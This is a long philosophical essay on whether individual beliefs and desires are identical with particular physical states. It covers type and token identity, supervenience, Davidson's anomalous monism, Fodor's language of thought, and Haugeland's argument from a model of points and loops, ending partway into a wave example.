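# Token identity of mental and physical states: do beliefs and goals name particular internal states?

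## What token identity says, and the ideas needed to state it

The token identity thesis, also called token physicalism, holds that each individual belief, desire or thought is the same thing as some individual physical state or event, presumably one in the brain. Whether it is true depends partly on what people are doing when they say what somebody believes.

The remark "she believes the shop is shut" might name a state inside her that began when she read the notice on the door and now explains why she stays at home. Or it might describe her as a whole. She won't set out for the shop, she would tell a neighbour not to bother, and she would be surprised to see someone come out with a full bag. If the remark names an inner state, it makes sense to ask which one, but that question may have no answer if the remark describes the whole person.

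Early materialists disagreed about whether beliefs are states of the brain. David Armstrong identified both beliefs and desires with brain states. U.T. Place had argued in 1956 that consciousness is a brain process, but he refused to extend the claim to beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* recounts, he compared them to the horsepower of a car, which the car has but which is not one of the engine's parts.

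Beliefs, desires and goals are intentional states, which means that they are about something. (The term covers much more than intentions.) That thing need not exist. Joe can want a unicorn, whereas he can kick a football only if there is one. Many of the classic papers discuss pain instead, and conclusions about pain don't necessarily apply to intentional states. In his lecture notes *Naturalism Week 2*, the philosopher Robert Brandom (2006) finds it much more plausible that beliefs lack any inner bearer than that pains and other raw feelings do.

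### Types, tokens, events and states

The terms "type" and "token" come from counting words. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving a note for a daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. The philosopher C.S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906 with a similar example, the twenty or so occurrences of "the" on a printed page.

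Mental states can also be counted by type or by token. "Pain is common after surgery" is about a type, since no single episode of pain is common. Fodor (1980) gives the example of John and Mary, who both believe that water flows and so are in the same type of mental state. But John's state and Mary's state are separate tokens, and his might end while hers continues.

The comparison with words can mislead, though, because anyone can point to the ink that makes up a written word, while beliefs have no such agreed starting point. Liebesman notes that philosophers dispute whether mental states are concrete things at all, even if their tokens seem to be particulars. "Her token belief" means only her believing this now. It is a further claim that her belief has a vehicle, an internal item that carries its content as ink marks carry the meaning of a sentence.

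An event, such as her reading the notice, happens and is then over. A state, such as her believing that the shop is shut, can last all afternoon, even while she naps and thinks of nothing. Putnam's *Meaning of meaning* describes a sense in which a state is just something true of an individual at a time, so that being five feet tall, being in pain and being a thousand miles from Paris are all states. Being a thousand miles from Paris is not something inside a person, so calling belief a state does not show that it is an internal item.

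Some versions of token identity are about events and others are about states. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) formulates it as the claim that all the events the sciences talk about are physical events. *On token physicalism and anomalous monism* (1983) formulates it as the claim that whenever a person is in a mental state, being in that particular state is identical to being in some state of the brain or central nervous system. An argument that succeeds for events, such as noticing or deciding, may not succeed for states, such as a belief someone has held for years.

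### From type identity to token identity

The identity theory began as type identity, the claim that each kind of mental state is the same as some kind of physical state, as temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. In *Sensations and brain processes*, one of the theory's best-known statements, J.J.C. Smart (1959) insists that the "is" in "a sensation is a brain process" expresses strict identity, as in "lightning is an electric discharge". The flash and the discharge are one thing under two descriptions, unlike a burglar and his footprint, which are correlated but distinct.

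Hilary Putnam raised the objection that turned most philosophers away from this view. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argues that a defender of type identity must find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in a creature unable to feel pain. The same must hold for every other psychological state. If hunger has one physical basis in a mammal and a different one in an octopus, the theory fails. Putnam allows that evolution might have produced the same basis everywhere, since octopus and mammal eyes developed very similar structures independently, but he thinks this very unlikely.

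The possibility of one kind of mental state with many physical bases goes by the name of multiple realisation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* lays out the argument from it roughly like this:

1. If pain is the same kind of state as physical state P, then necessarily anything in pain is in P, and anything in P is in pain.
2. It is possible for something to be in pain without being in P.
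3. So pain is not P.

A possible case is enough for the argument. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing could have one without the other.

None of this rules out the claim that each particular pain is some physical state or other. Fodor illustrates the difference with money. People can carry out a monetary exchange with strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signed cheque. Every such exchange may be a physical event, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if all of them, and only they, shared some feature that matters to physics. Economics can still have its own laws about exchanges without referring to any non-physical events. The same could be true of psychology, so token identity became the natural fallback. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role rather than by what it is made of, could also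 accept it.

Token identity is a weaker thesis than type identity. If every kind of mental event is a kind of physical event, then every individual mental event is physical. According to Fodor, the reverse does not follow, because one event can have two different properties. For example, the same event may be both a payment and a movement of paper, although being a payment is not the same property as being a movement of paper.

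The move from type identity to token identity may have been hasty. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, regards the case for type identity as still undecided, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists early replies on which apparently different bases share a neural property. One can also define the types more narrowly, so that human pain is one kind of brain process and octopus pain another. McGinn, in *Mental and Physical Events*, calls token identity by itself "hopelessly weak" as a theory of mind and brain. Token identity equates this thought with that brain event, but leaves open why an event with those physical properties should be a thought at all.

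### Leibniz's Law

According to Leibniz's Law, if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. One thing that is true of a but false of b is therefore enough to refute the claim that a is b.

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam imagines a critic who argues that a brain event and a feeling of pain must be two things, because the brain event has a certain intensity in volts and it makes no sense to say that of a feeling of pain. Smart considers a similar objection about after-images, the patches of colour people seem to see after looking at a bright light. The after-image is yellowy-orange, but a surgeon looking into the brain would see nothing of that colour.

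Smart answers that the theory identifies a brain process with the experience of having an after-image, not with the after-image itself, and that this experience isn't yellowy-orange either. Another objection is that a brain process can be swift or straight while an experience cannot. Smart replies that people have not yet given "a straight experience" a meaning but could do so. An identity theorist must therefore accept that if the process is inside someone's head, so is the experience. That sounds strange, but to refute the theory a critic has to show that it is false.

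A well-known mistake is to apply Leibniz's Law to what people know about a thing. What somebody knows about a thing depends on how they think of it, so a difference in knowledge does not show that there are two things. Suppose the professor of anatomy is also the dean of the medical school, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, although they are the same person. Similarly, people can know they are in pain without having heard of brain state S, but this does not show that pain is distinct from S. Putnam points out that if it did, the same reasoning would refute physics, because people can tell that a stove is hot without knowing anything about molecules.

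A sound refutation of token identity must therefore identify a feature that the belief has, however anyone describes it, and that every candidate physical state lacks. The obvious features to check are where a state is, when it began and what could have happened to it.

### Local and global supervenience

Many philosophers who gave up type identity still thought that the mental depends on the physical, and they borrowed the word "supervenience" to describe this dependence. One set of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second.

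The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original because these features supervene locally, meaning that any two objects with the same physical make-up share them. But the copy may have a different price, and El Greco did not paint it.

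Authorship can still supervene globally. Compare whole worlds this time instead of single objects, and suppose that two worlds match in every physical detail, including whose hand held which brush and when. It is hard to see how the worlds could then differ over which canvas is the forgery. Applied to the mind, the two definitions read:

- **Local supervenience:** if two individuals are physically alike, in the same world or in different ones, they are mentally alike.
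- **Global supervenience:** if two whole worlds are physically alike, they are mentally alike.

The choice between local and global supervenience matters for beliefs. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that its inhabitants call "water" but that is not H2O. Your double there, exactly like you on the inside, has thoughts about that other liquid. If this is right, what a person believes does not supervene on her own body, although it may still supervene on the physical state of her whole world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied that a local thesis can still hold if a person's physical properties include relations to her surroundings, such as contact with H2O.

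Kim also showed how little the global thesis rules out. A world that differs physically from ours only by one extra ammonia molecule in a ring of Saturn is not a physical duplicate of ours, so global supervenience allows it to contain no minds at all. Anyone who thinks that minds depend on brains will want a stronger thesis.

The term "weak supervenience" has been used for two different theses. John Haugeland, the philosopher who argued that beliefs are not identical with physical states, used it for the global thesis. Kim used it for the local thesis that, within any single world, individuals who are physically alike are mentally alike. Neither thesis implies the other. Kim's doesn't compare individuals across worlds, so it allows a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has a mind, which Haugeland's rules out. Haugeland's allows two people in one world to be alike inside but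 differ in what they believe because their surroundings differ, which Kim's rules out unless surroundings count as part of the physical likeness. "Global supervenience" is a less ambiguous name for Haugeland's thesis.

### Three separate questions

With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull apart three questions that discussions of belief often run together:

1. Do the physical facts fix the mental facts?
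2. Is each belief, desire or thought a physical state or event?
3. Does each belief have its own internal part?

The physical facts could fix the mental facts without any belief being a physical state. A dualist, who thinks that mind and body are distinct, can accept that minds never differ without a physical difference, as long as this holds because of laws of nature. Fodor likewise points out that laws pairing each psychological property with a physical one would still allow psychological events that are not physical.

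Even a connection stronger than a law of nature does not establish identity. Facts about individual plumbers fix every fact about the average plumber, with no possible exception, yet the average plumber is not identical with any individual plumber. Haugeland's position has this general form. Brandom calls it "facts-without-objects physicalism" because it holds that physical facts settle what everyone believes without each belief being identical with a physical item.

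Token identity does not imply supervenience, the claim that physical facts fix mental facts, either. Even if every mental event is a physical event, two events of exactly the same physical sort could differ mentally. Donald Davidson argued for token identity and accepted supervenience as an additional commitment.

Even if each belief is a physical state, it may not have its own part of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot aeroplane that finds its way from Melbourne to Sydney using something like an electronic map, and suggests that human beliefs may likewise be information read off a single map-like representation. Defenders of token identity then face a problem if they identify each belief with the whole map. A person's belief about a shop and her belief about a bank would both be identical to the map, and therefore to each other, which is absurd.

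One solution is to identify each belief with a different physical condition of the same whole. A guitar string's tension and temperature are distinct physical states, but neither has its own section of the string. Similarly, somebody could hold that her belief about the shop is a physical state of her brain without expecting a scanner to find a piece of brain that is only that belief.

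## The case that every mental event is a physical event

It is one thing to show that a belief could be a physical state of the whole brain, and another to show that it is one. The best-known argument for token identity comes from Davidson's *Mental Events*, a paper of 1970, and it uses no evidence about brains at all. Davidson starts from three principles:

1. **Causal interaction.** At least some mental events have physical causes or physical effects.
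2. **Cause and law.** Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair.
3. **The anomalism of the mental.** There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events. ("Anomalism" here means lawlessness.)

A strict law has no exceptions, because its conditions cover everything that could prevent the effect. "Matches light when struck" is not strict, since wet matches don't.

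Davidson illustrates the first principle with the battleship Bismarck. If someone sank it, then that person's perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to cause the sinking. Physical events also cause mental events. When a man sees a ship approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe that it is coming.

The three principles seem to conflict. If a decision makes a hand move, and a strict law must cover every cause and its effect, then a strict law should connect decisions of that sort with movements of that sort, but the third principle rules this out. Davidson keeps all three principles and argues that they are consistent only if the decision is a physical event.

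### From the three principles to identity

Davidson's solution depends on the difference between an event and its descriptions. He takes an event to be a particular occurrence that happens once, at a particular time, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in A.D. 79. That same event can also be described as the cause of the destruction of Pompeii.

Causation holds between events however we describe them, but a law applies to an event only under a suitable description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. The explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day, so the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, even though no law connects newsworthiness with collapsing bridges.

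Now suppose that a woman reads a notice on a shop door, decides to go home, and turns round. Davidson's argument applies to her like this:

1. Her decision caused her feet to move, which is a physical event.
2. So there is a strict law that covers the two events under some description of each.
3. That law does not describe the first event as a decision to go home, because strict laws contain no mental terms.
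4. So the first event has some other description, one that fits a strict law. Davidson thinks that only physics can supply such descriptions.
5. The first event therefore has a physical description, which is all it takes to be a physical event.

Since the first event was her decision, her decision is a physical event, though the argument doesn't show which one. Davidson accepts this and adds that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict a single decision, described as a decision.

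Earlier identity theorists had generally assumed that the evidence for identity must come from laws pairing mental kinds with physical kinds. Davidson separates the two issues, which gives four possible positions:

| | Strict laws connect the mental and the physical | No strict laws connect them |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental events are physical** | Nomological monism (most earlier materialists) | Anomalous monism (Davidson) |
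| **Mental events are not physical** | Nomological dualism (for example, the view that the mental and the physical run in parallel) | Anomalous dualism (Descartes) |

Davidson counts an event as mental if it has a description that uses a verb such as "believe", "intend" or "notice". This definition is too broad. Suppose two stars collide in distant space just as Jones notices a pencil rolling across his desk. The collision counts as mental because it can be described as "the collision that happened when Jones noticed the pencil". Davidson accepts this because he wants to show that all mental events are physical, and a few extra events that are obviously physical don't weaken that conclusion.

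A more serious limit, which Davidson acknowledges, is that his theory does not cover states if states differ from events. In that case, the argument applies to the woman's coming to believe that the shop is shut, but not to her continuing to believe it for the rest of the afternoon. This matters because most of the beliefs that people ascribe to each other last.

### Why Davidson denies psychophysical laws

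The third principle rules out two kinds of law. The first is a strict law with only mental terms. Davidson argues that such a law is impossible because the mind is not a closed system. A blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought, so a law that mentions only thoughts will have exceptions.

That leaves psychophysical laws, which combine mental and physical terms. Davidson allows that for each mental term there may be some complicated physical term that is true of exactly the same events, but he denies that anyone could have good reason to treat such a match as a strict law.

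Davidson begins by arguing that behaviourists could not define beliefs in terms of behaviour alone, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked. We then have to add that he understands English, made the sound on purpose, and meant it as an answer, and every such addition brings in another mental condition.

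This interdependence can't be the whole explanation, though, since physical concepts depend on each other too. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If someone measured all three and found the third longer than the first, we would suspect the method of measurement or wonder whether the rods were rigid. We could not drop the rule, because without it there would be no such thing as length.

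According to Davidson, we can ascribe a belief to someone only as part of a pattern of attitudes that mostly makes sense, and nothing in physics corresponds to this requirement of rationality.

Suppose neuroscientists find a certain brain pattern in everyone who believes that a particular shop is shut. They then meet a man who has the pattern but is setting off for the shop with a list and tells his neighbour that it is open. They could insist that he believes it is shut, but they would then be using "believes" to mean something else, which Davidson calls changing the subject. If they keep the ordinary standard for belief, their law linking the pattern to the belief has an exception.

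Davidson says none of this amounts to a proof. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to supply one. He starts from the principle that anyone who believes that p, and that p implies q, ought to believe q. This principle seems necessary, whereas the laws of physics could have been different. If psychophysical laws existed, they would let us derive the principle from a law of physics, and it would then hold only because physics happens to be as it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim's principle is also meant to describe what people actually believe, which makes it a strict psychological law, and Davidson says such laws cannot exist.

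William Child argued instead that generalisations about people depend on too much context to become strict. But a strict law about when struck matches light would also have to be enormously complicated. The third principle may still be true, and psychology has no laws that are generally regarded as strict, but the arguments that none can be found are incomplete.

### Does physics supply the strict laws?

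Few philosophers doubt that decisions cause bodily movements. The claims that a strict law covers every such case, and that this law belongs to physics, are easier to doubt.

One objection is that we are often sure what caused something without believing in any exceptionless generalisation. We know that striking this match lit it, and also that many struck matches fail to light. Davidson can reply that the strict law uses different terms, perhaps terms for the molecules in the match head. But this reply needs good reasons for thinking that such a law exists, and nobody can state the law.

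Nancy Cartwright argued in the 1980s that physics doesn't have these laws either. In her view the laws of physics are true only when conditions are right, and most of what happens falls under no law.

Jens Harbecke made a related point in 2013 about the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a given amount of gas. The law has no exceptions for ideal gases, but it connects properties that the gas has at a single moment, whereas a cause comes before its effect. To turn it into a causal law, we have to describe a change over time. For example, if a gas sits in a heat bath, which keeps its temperature constant, and someone slowly squeezes it to half its volume, its pressure doubles. But if someone lifts the container out of the bath halfway through, the squeezing warms the gas and the pressure more than doubles, so the causal law fails even though PV =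 nRT is still true at every moment.

The gas law is an easy target, since nobody thinks it is fundamental. Davidson's defenders have several replies to the broader objection:

- **Chance is not a problem.** Quantum mechanics suggests that some events have no cause that guarantees them. But a law of probability can still be strict if it mentions everything relevant. If the effect doesn't occur, there is then nothing further to cite.
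- **The laws may belong to a future physics.** Davidson later wrote that one could at best hope to find strict laws in a developed physics. Critics answer that he defines physical events as those that a physical description picks out, and that a description nobody has formulated can't pick out anything. This answer seems weak. Things had electric charge long before anyone had a word for it, and Davidson could define physical events by their properties instead.
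- **The laws may cover large regions.** Davidson suggested in 1999 that a strict law would connect one distribution of matter and forces across a region with a later distribution. Such a law could include anything nearby that might interfere.

The last reply leaves Davidson with a weaker claim. A law of that kind would describe the woman together with the door, the street and much else, and it need not describe her decision separately. Davidson had originally held that physical terms could single out each mental event, but he now said only that some physical description applies to each one.

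We also need a reason to expect that a developed physics will contain strict laws. Davidson argued in 1995 that we need laws to tell real changes from merely verbal ones. For example, chemists no longer describe burning as a loss of phlogiston, because no genuine laws mention phlogiston. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could draw this distinction just as well with laws that hold only "other things being equal". The second principle therefore remains an assumption, as Davidson called it in 1970.

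Michael Antony pointed out another problem in 2003. If strict laws exist only in physics, the second principle alone shows that every cause and every effect is a physical event, so the third principle is unnecessary. Token identity would still follow, but the argument would no longer support Davidson's most striking claim, that the lawlessness of the mind helps to show that mental events are physical.

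One can also argue for identity without appealing to strict laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* sets out a very simple version: some mental events have physical effects, and every physical effect has a physical cause, so those mental events are physical causes, assuming the effects don't each have two separate causes. David Lewis used a similar argument in 1966 to defend type identity. But Descartes would reject the second premise, since he thought that some bodily movements have mental causes and no physical ones, whereas he could have accepted each of Davidson's three principles.

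### Fodor's argument from the special sciences

Fodor reached token physicalism differently, while arguing against the view that every science must eventually reduce to physics. The "special sciences" of his title are all the sciences other than physics, from geology to economics.

On the account of reduction that Fodor attacks, suppose that economics has a law on which events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce it to physics, we need three further laws:

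- S₁ ↔ P₁ (an event is of economic kind S₁ if and only if it is of physical kind P₁)
- S₂ ↔ P₂ (the same for the second pair of kinds)
- P₁ → P₂ (events of kind P₁ bring about events of kind P₂)

The first two are bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of one science with that of another. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. A bridge law for it would have to name one physical kind that covers shells, banknotes, cheques and every other form of payment that people could ever invent. Fodor says that an immortal "econophysicist" at the end of history might write a physical description that fits all the payments ever made, but it would only list those payments, which would not make it a law.

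Fodor argues that joining everything on the list with "or" does not make it a single kind. It is a law that sunlight falling on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat. It doesn't follow that there is a law by which either sunlight on plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. Splitting money into a separate kind for each physical form would not help either, because there would then be no general law about money.

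Token physicalism needs no bridge laws, because the laws of physics can explain the effects of each individual payment. It also allows economic laws to have exceptions, since one physical form of payment might fail to have the usual result even if the laws of physics never fail. Fodor thinks multiple realisation probably puts psychology in the same position as economics, especially if a machine could share our psychology without having neurons.

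Fodor takes it for granted that physics applies to everything, and shows that we can accept this without accepting reduction. He does not prove token physicalism, but he explains what evidence would support it. Suppose that researchers found a neural event at the same place and time as each psychological event, but that the neural events belonged to many different kinds. He argues that this would be as good evidence as finding a single kind, provided that the neural events shared whatever makes the psychological events alike, such as their effects on behaviour.

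Fodor also holds that special sciences exist because of how the world is, and not just because physics is too hard to apply to subjects such as money. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, argues that this is "immensely implausible" if it means that the laws of the special sciences are independent of a complete physics. This objection would be a problem for Fodor's account of laws, but it would not refute token physicalism.

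### The language of thought

In 1975, Fodor went further than either of these arguments by proposing that a belief has its own place or structure in the brain. According to his language of thought hypothesis, we think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, the central claim is that a person believes something exactly when she stands in a particular relation to an inner sentence with that meaning.

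A person stands in this relation to a sentence when they use it in the way typical of belief, for example as a premise in reasoning. Philosophers often call this having the sentence in one's "belief box". A person with the same sentence in their "desire box" would want it to be true.

In a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, Fodor argues that psychology needs the sentence to distinguish thinking that Marvin is melancholy from thinking that Sam is, and the relation to distinguish thinking that Marvin is melancholy from hoping or doubting it.

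The inner sentences have parts. Someone who believes that the shop is shut and the bank is open has a complex sentence in her head, and one part of it is the sentence she would have if she believed only that the shop is shut. Reasoning is a series of such sentences, each helping to cause the next. Someone with inner sentences for "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" can then form one for "Moby Dick is a mammal".

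Supporters of the language of thought hypothesis generally assume that each inner sentence is something neural. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that they mean "quite literally" that a person who has a belief has a sentence with that content written in her head. On this view, every such belief has a vehicle, the inner sentence that carries its content.

This is a much stronger claim than Davidson's. He needs only some physical description of the woman's decision, and that description might include her whole brain or much of the street. His argument would be unaffected if neuroscientists proved that there are no sentences in the brain. But the language of thought applies to lasting beliefs as well as momentary events. If it is true and its sentences are neural, we can say what the belief she held all afternoon consists in, which Davidson's argument cannot explain.

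The stronger claim that beliefs are sentences in the head is also easier to refute. You believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but you had presumably never thought about it, so it is hard to see how that sentence could already have been in your head. Fodor responds by limiting his theory to beliefs that play a causal role in someone's thinking, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". His theory requires an inner sentence only when you consider the question and use the answer, so it does not cover everything that we would ordinarily call a belief.

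Daniel Dennett raised another difficulty in a review of Fodor's book. A programmer had said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early". Fodor's defenders distinguish a system's representations from its rules for handling them. In their view, the program represented chess positions, and its tendency to move the queen early resulted from how it processed those representations. This is a fair reply about the program, but it doesn't settle which of a person's beliefs are representations, like those of the chess positions, and which are only tendencies, like moving the queen early.

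Some philosophers accept inner representations but think that they resemble maps or pictures. Sentences can more easily express beliefs such as "if the singer is ill, either the concert is off or someone else will sing", because it is hard to draw an "if" or an "or" on a map. Fodor originally argued that our best psychological theories require a language of thought. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recent defenders of the language of thought tend to treat it as a working hypothesis with several competitors.

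### Is token identity too weak?

Some critics think that token identity could be true and still explain almost nothing about how minds depend on brains. McGinn compares mental events to soldiers who also have civilian jobs. Every colonel and every corporal might be identical with some teacher, tailor or lawyer, but being a tailor does not make anybody a colonel. Token identity likewise allows every pain, tickle and sensation of red to be an event of a single neural kind. If that were so, we would conclude that the brain has little to do with what sort of experience a person is having.

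Davidson's later retreat makes the complaint more pressing. If a mental event needs only some physical description, then "it happened in the Milky Way" might be enough. Antony and Noa Latham have also argued that an event could have a physical description and still include an immaterial mind's thinking as a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if every physical event has a physical explanation, the immaterial part would have no effects, so nobody could have evidence for it. That is a good reason not to believe in such events, but it relies on a claim about explanation that goes beyond token identity.

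Davidson himself adds a supervenience claim about events, that any two that are physically alike are mentally alike. This rules out McGinn's case if the pain and the tickle are exactly alike physically, and not just of the same general kind. McGinn objects that Davidson merely stipulates supervenience. If mental kinds were physical kinds, we would understand why the physical facts fix the mental ones, but Davidson rejects that explanation and offers no other.

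Supervenience also seems to conflict with Davidson's third principle. If any event with a certain complete set of physical properties must be a decision to go home, then "events with those properties are decisions to go home" looks like a strict psychophysical law. Davidson replied that a change in a mental property may go with a different physical change on each occasion, but that seems only to replace one strict law with many. He also suggested that the correlations hold only when other things are equal. That would remove the conflict, but it would make the mind's dependence on the brain weaker than most materialists want.

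Fodor has more to offer here. He thinks that the aim of reduction should be to explain the physical mechanisms by which events come to obey the laws of psychology. If what makes an event a decision is its typical causes and effects, then neuroscience could explain why a particular neural event has them, and so why it counts as a decision. That would answer McGinn's question without type identity, but only if causes and effects really are what make a mental event the kind of event it is. (Critics of Davidson have pressed a further charge, that on his view the mental properties of an event do no causal work.)

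Other philosophers think that materialists don't need token identity. John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby doubt that every mental event can be described in the language of physics, which would require giving it an exact place and time. McDowell points out that people are made of stuff and events are not. We can therefore say that a person consists entirely of matter without claiming that each of her thoughts is identical with some physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this revives an old problem for Descartes, which is to explain where a decision acts on the body if it has no exact location.

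## Haugeland's case that beliefs are not identical with physical states

McDowell and Hornsby think that materialists don't need token identity. John Haugeland agreed, and also argued that token identity is probably false of beliefs. His papers "Weak Supervenience" (1982) and "Ontological Supervenience" (1984) are both included in his essay collection *Having Thought* (1998).

Haugeland was still a physicalist. In Brandom's terms, he accepted physical facts without physical objects, while Davidson accepts the reverse. For Davidson, each mental event is a physical event, but the fact that a particular event is a decision to go home cannot be stated in the terms of physics.

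"Weak Supervenience" contains two main arguments. One is a proof that the physical facts could fix the facts about belief without any belief being a physical item. The other starts from a case in physics where large-scale events are not identical with small-scale events, and raises the question of why psychology should be different.

### Points and loops

Haugeland's supervenience is global and is stated as a relation between two vocabularies. Brandom (2006), in *Naturalism Week 3*, defines it as the condition that no two possible worlds agree on every fact statable in the base vocabulary but disagree on a fact statable in the other. This definition concerns only which sentences are true in which worlds, so it does not require any word in one vocabulary to name the same thing as any word in the other.

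Haugeland's example uses a language for talking about loops, which consist of points. The details of the following small version are invented. A display has fifteen points, in five rows of three, and each point is either dark or light. That allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, and we can treat each pattern as a possible world. Here is the one that looks like the digit 8:

```
● ● ●
● ○ ●
● ● ●
● ○ ●
● ● ●
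```

Two people describe the display. One uses only sentences about points, such as "the middle point of the second row is light". The other uses only sentences about loops, such as "there are three loops" or "two of the loops are the same length". A loop is a closed chain of at least four dark points. You can trace it by moving up, down or sideways from one dark point to the next until you return to the start, without visiting any other point twice.

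The 8 has thirteen dark points and three loops. The loops around the upper and lower holes have eight points each, and the loop around the outside of the figure has twelve. If the point at the centre turns light, the 8 becomes a 0, with a single loop.

Which points are dark and which are light determines what loops there are. Two displays therefore can't differ in their loops unless they differ in at least one point, so the loop language supervenes on the point language. But no loop is identical with a point. The upper loop, for example, has eight points and surrounds a hole, and neither is true of any point, so by Leibniz's Law the loop isn't a point.

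The loops depend on the points, but not the reverse. If the middle point of the top row turns light, the 8 loses its upper and outer loops and keeps the lower one. If the middle point of the bottom row turns light instead, only the upper loop remains. Each display then has exactly one loop, of eight points, so the two differ in their points but not in the number or length of their loops. Similarly, two people could share a belief without being physically alike.

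Loops are a better example than the average plumber of how one set of facts can fix another without identity, because loops can be seen and counted. Nobody thinks that the average plumber exists, so a critic could say that this happens only when one of the two vocabularies isn't really about anything.

### What the model proves

The loop model is a consistency proof. It describes a possible case in which the facts about points fix the facts about loops, even though no loop is a point. So even if physical facts fix what everyone believes, it does not follow that each belief is some physical item, though many people find that inference natural.

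The model does not show that token identity is false. Suppose an electrician numbers the lamps in the same display and describes it with sentences like "lamp 7 is off". The electrician's language also supervenes on the point language, but each lamp is one of the points. Supervenience is therefore compatible with both identity and its absence, and we need another argument to decide whether beliefs are more like loops or lamps.

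It also doesn't show that facts about belief supervene on physical facts. We can tell that supervenience holds for the display because we defined a loop in terms of dark points and know exactly which worlds are possible. We have no such definition of belief, and Brandom points out that it isn't clear which worlds we should compare. If every logically possible world counts, supervenience fails, because there is no contradiction in supposing that two worlds differ mentally but not physically. If we compare only physically possible worlds, the argument seems circular, because we wanted to know whether minds could vary independently of the physical facts in those worlds.

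Haugeland also needs a reason for accepting supervenience that doesn't depend on each belief having its own physical description. One possible reason, Brandom suggests, is that physics can explain everything physical without help from any other science. But if Haugeland develops this by saying that each event has a physical description under which physics explains it, he has returned to token identity. He could say instead, for example, that what people believe depends entirely on their behavior and surroundings, and that physics fixes both. That would avoid the problem, but it is a substantial theory of belief, and the loop model doesn't support it.

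### Does supervenience bring reduction back?

Another worry is that supervenience may commit Haugeland to more than he wants. One could use the point language to describe every pattern that contains exactly three loops, then join the descriptions with "or". The result would be a very long sentence that is true in exactly the same worlds as "there are three loops". On this display, then, anything that can be said in the loop language can be defined in the point language.

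A theorem by the logician Evert Beth gives a similar result for a much larger class of cases. It applies to theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", whose terms are divided into base terms and the rest. A model of such a theory is any structure in which all its sentences are true. Beth proved that if any two models that agree about the base terms also agree about the rest, then the theory contains an explicit definition of each remaining term using only base terms.

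That condition closely resembles supervenience. If the theorem applied to minds, every mental term would be definable in physical terms. That is close to the reduction that Putnam and Fodor had persuaded most philosophers to give up.

Hellman and Thompson reply, as Brandom describes it, that Beth's theorem is about all the models of a theory, while supervenience is about possible worlds, and there may be no first-order theory whose models correspond to exactly those worlds. For instance, the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world. Gödel proved that no consistent theory whose axioms a machine could list proves all of these truths, so any such theory has models that don't correspond to any possible world.

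Even without this reply, reduction of this sort wouldn't establish token identity. Every sentence about loops on the display can be translated into the point language, yet no loop is a point. The translation gives the conditions under which a sentence about loops is true, without identifying any loop with a point.

*Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism* (2000) extends the objection to properties. It argues that a physicalist must explain how physical properties constrain all the others, and that any entailment strong enough to do this makes the other properties physical too. If that is right, believing that the shop is shut is a physical property of the woman who believes it, though perhaps an extremely complicated one.

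This would restore part of the identity theory that Haugeland rejects. Her believing would be a physical state in the broad sense of "state" that covers even being a thousand miles from Paris. Haugeland could still deny that her belief is a particular item, as a loop or a point is, but he would have to qualify his claim that it isn't a physical state.

### A case from within physics

The loop model shows that token identity could fail even though physical facts fix everything. Haugeland's other argument is meant to show that token identity actually fails within physics. Brandom classes it as a "many-levels" argument because it relies on physics describing the world at more than one level.

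Putnam gave the best-known argument of this kind. A rigid round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal, because the sides of the hole are only about 0.7 inches long. The explanation is the same whether the peg is made of steel or glass. A description of every particle in one peg and board would explain more about that case, such as why the peg is rigid and when it would crumble, but it wouldn't apply to other materials.

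The peg example shows that one event can have two good explanations. But the peg's getting stuck may still be the same event as a huge number of particles pushing against each other. Haugeland needs a case where a large-scale event is not identical with any small-scale event.

Waves on water can illustrate how that might happen. In a made-up example, the crests of two waves reach a floating cork from opposite sides at the same moment. The wave from the left would raise the water under the cork by 3 cm on its own, and the wave from the right would raise it by 2 cm. The heights of small waves add up, so the water rises by 5 cm.

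Two waves have arrived, so two events have happened at the large scale, but at the small scale the water under the cork has risen only once. It is unclear which part of that rise was the arrival of the wave from the left.

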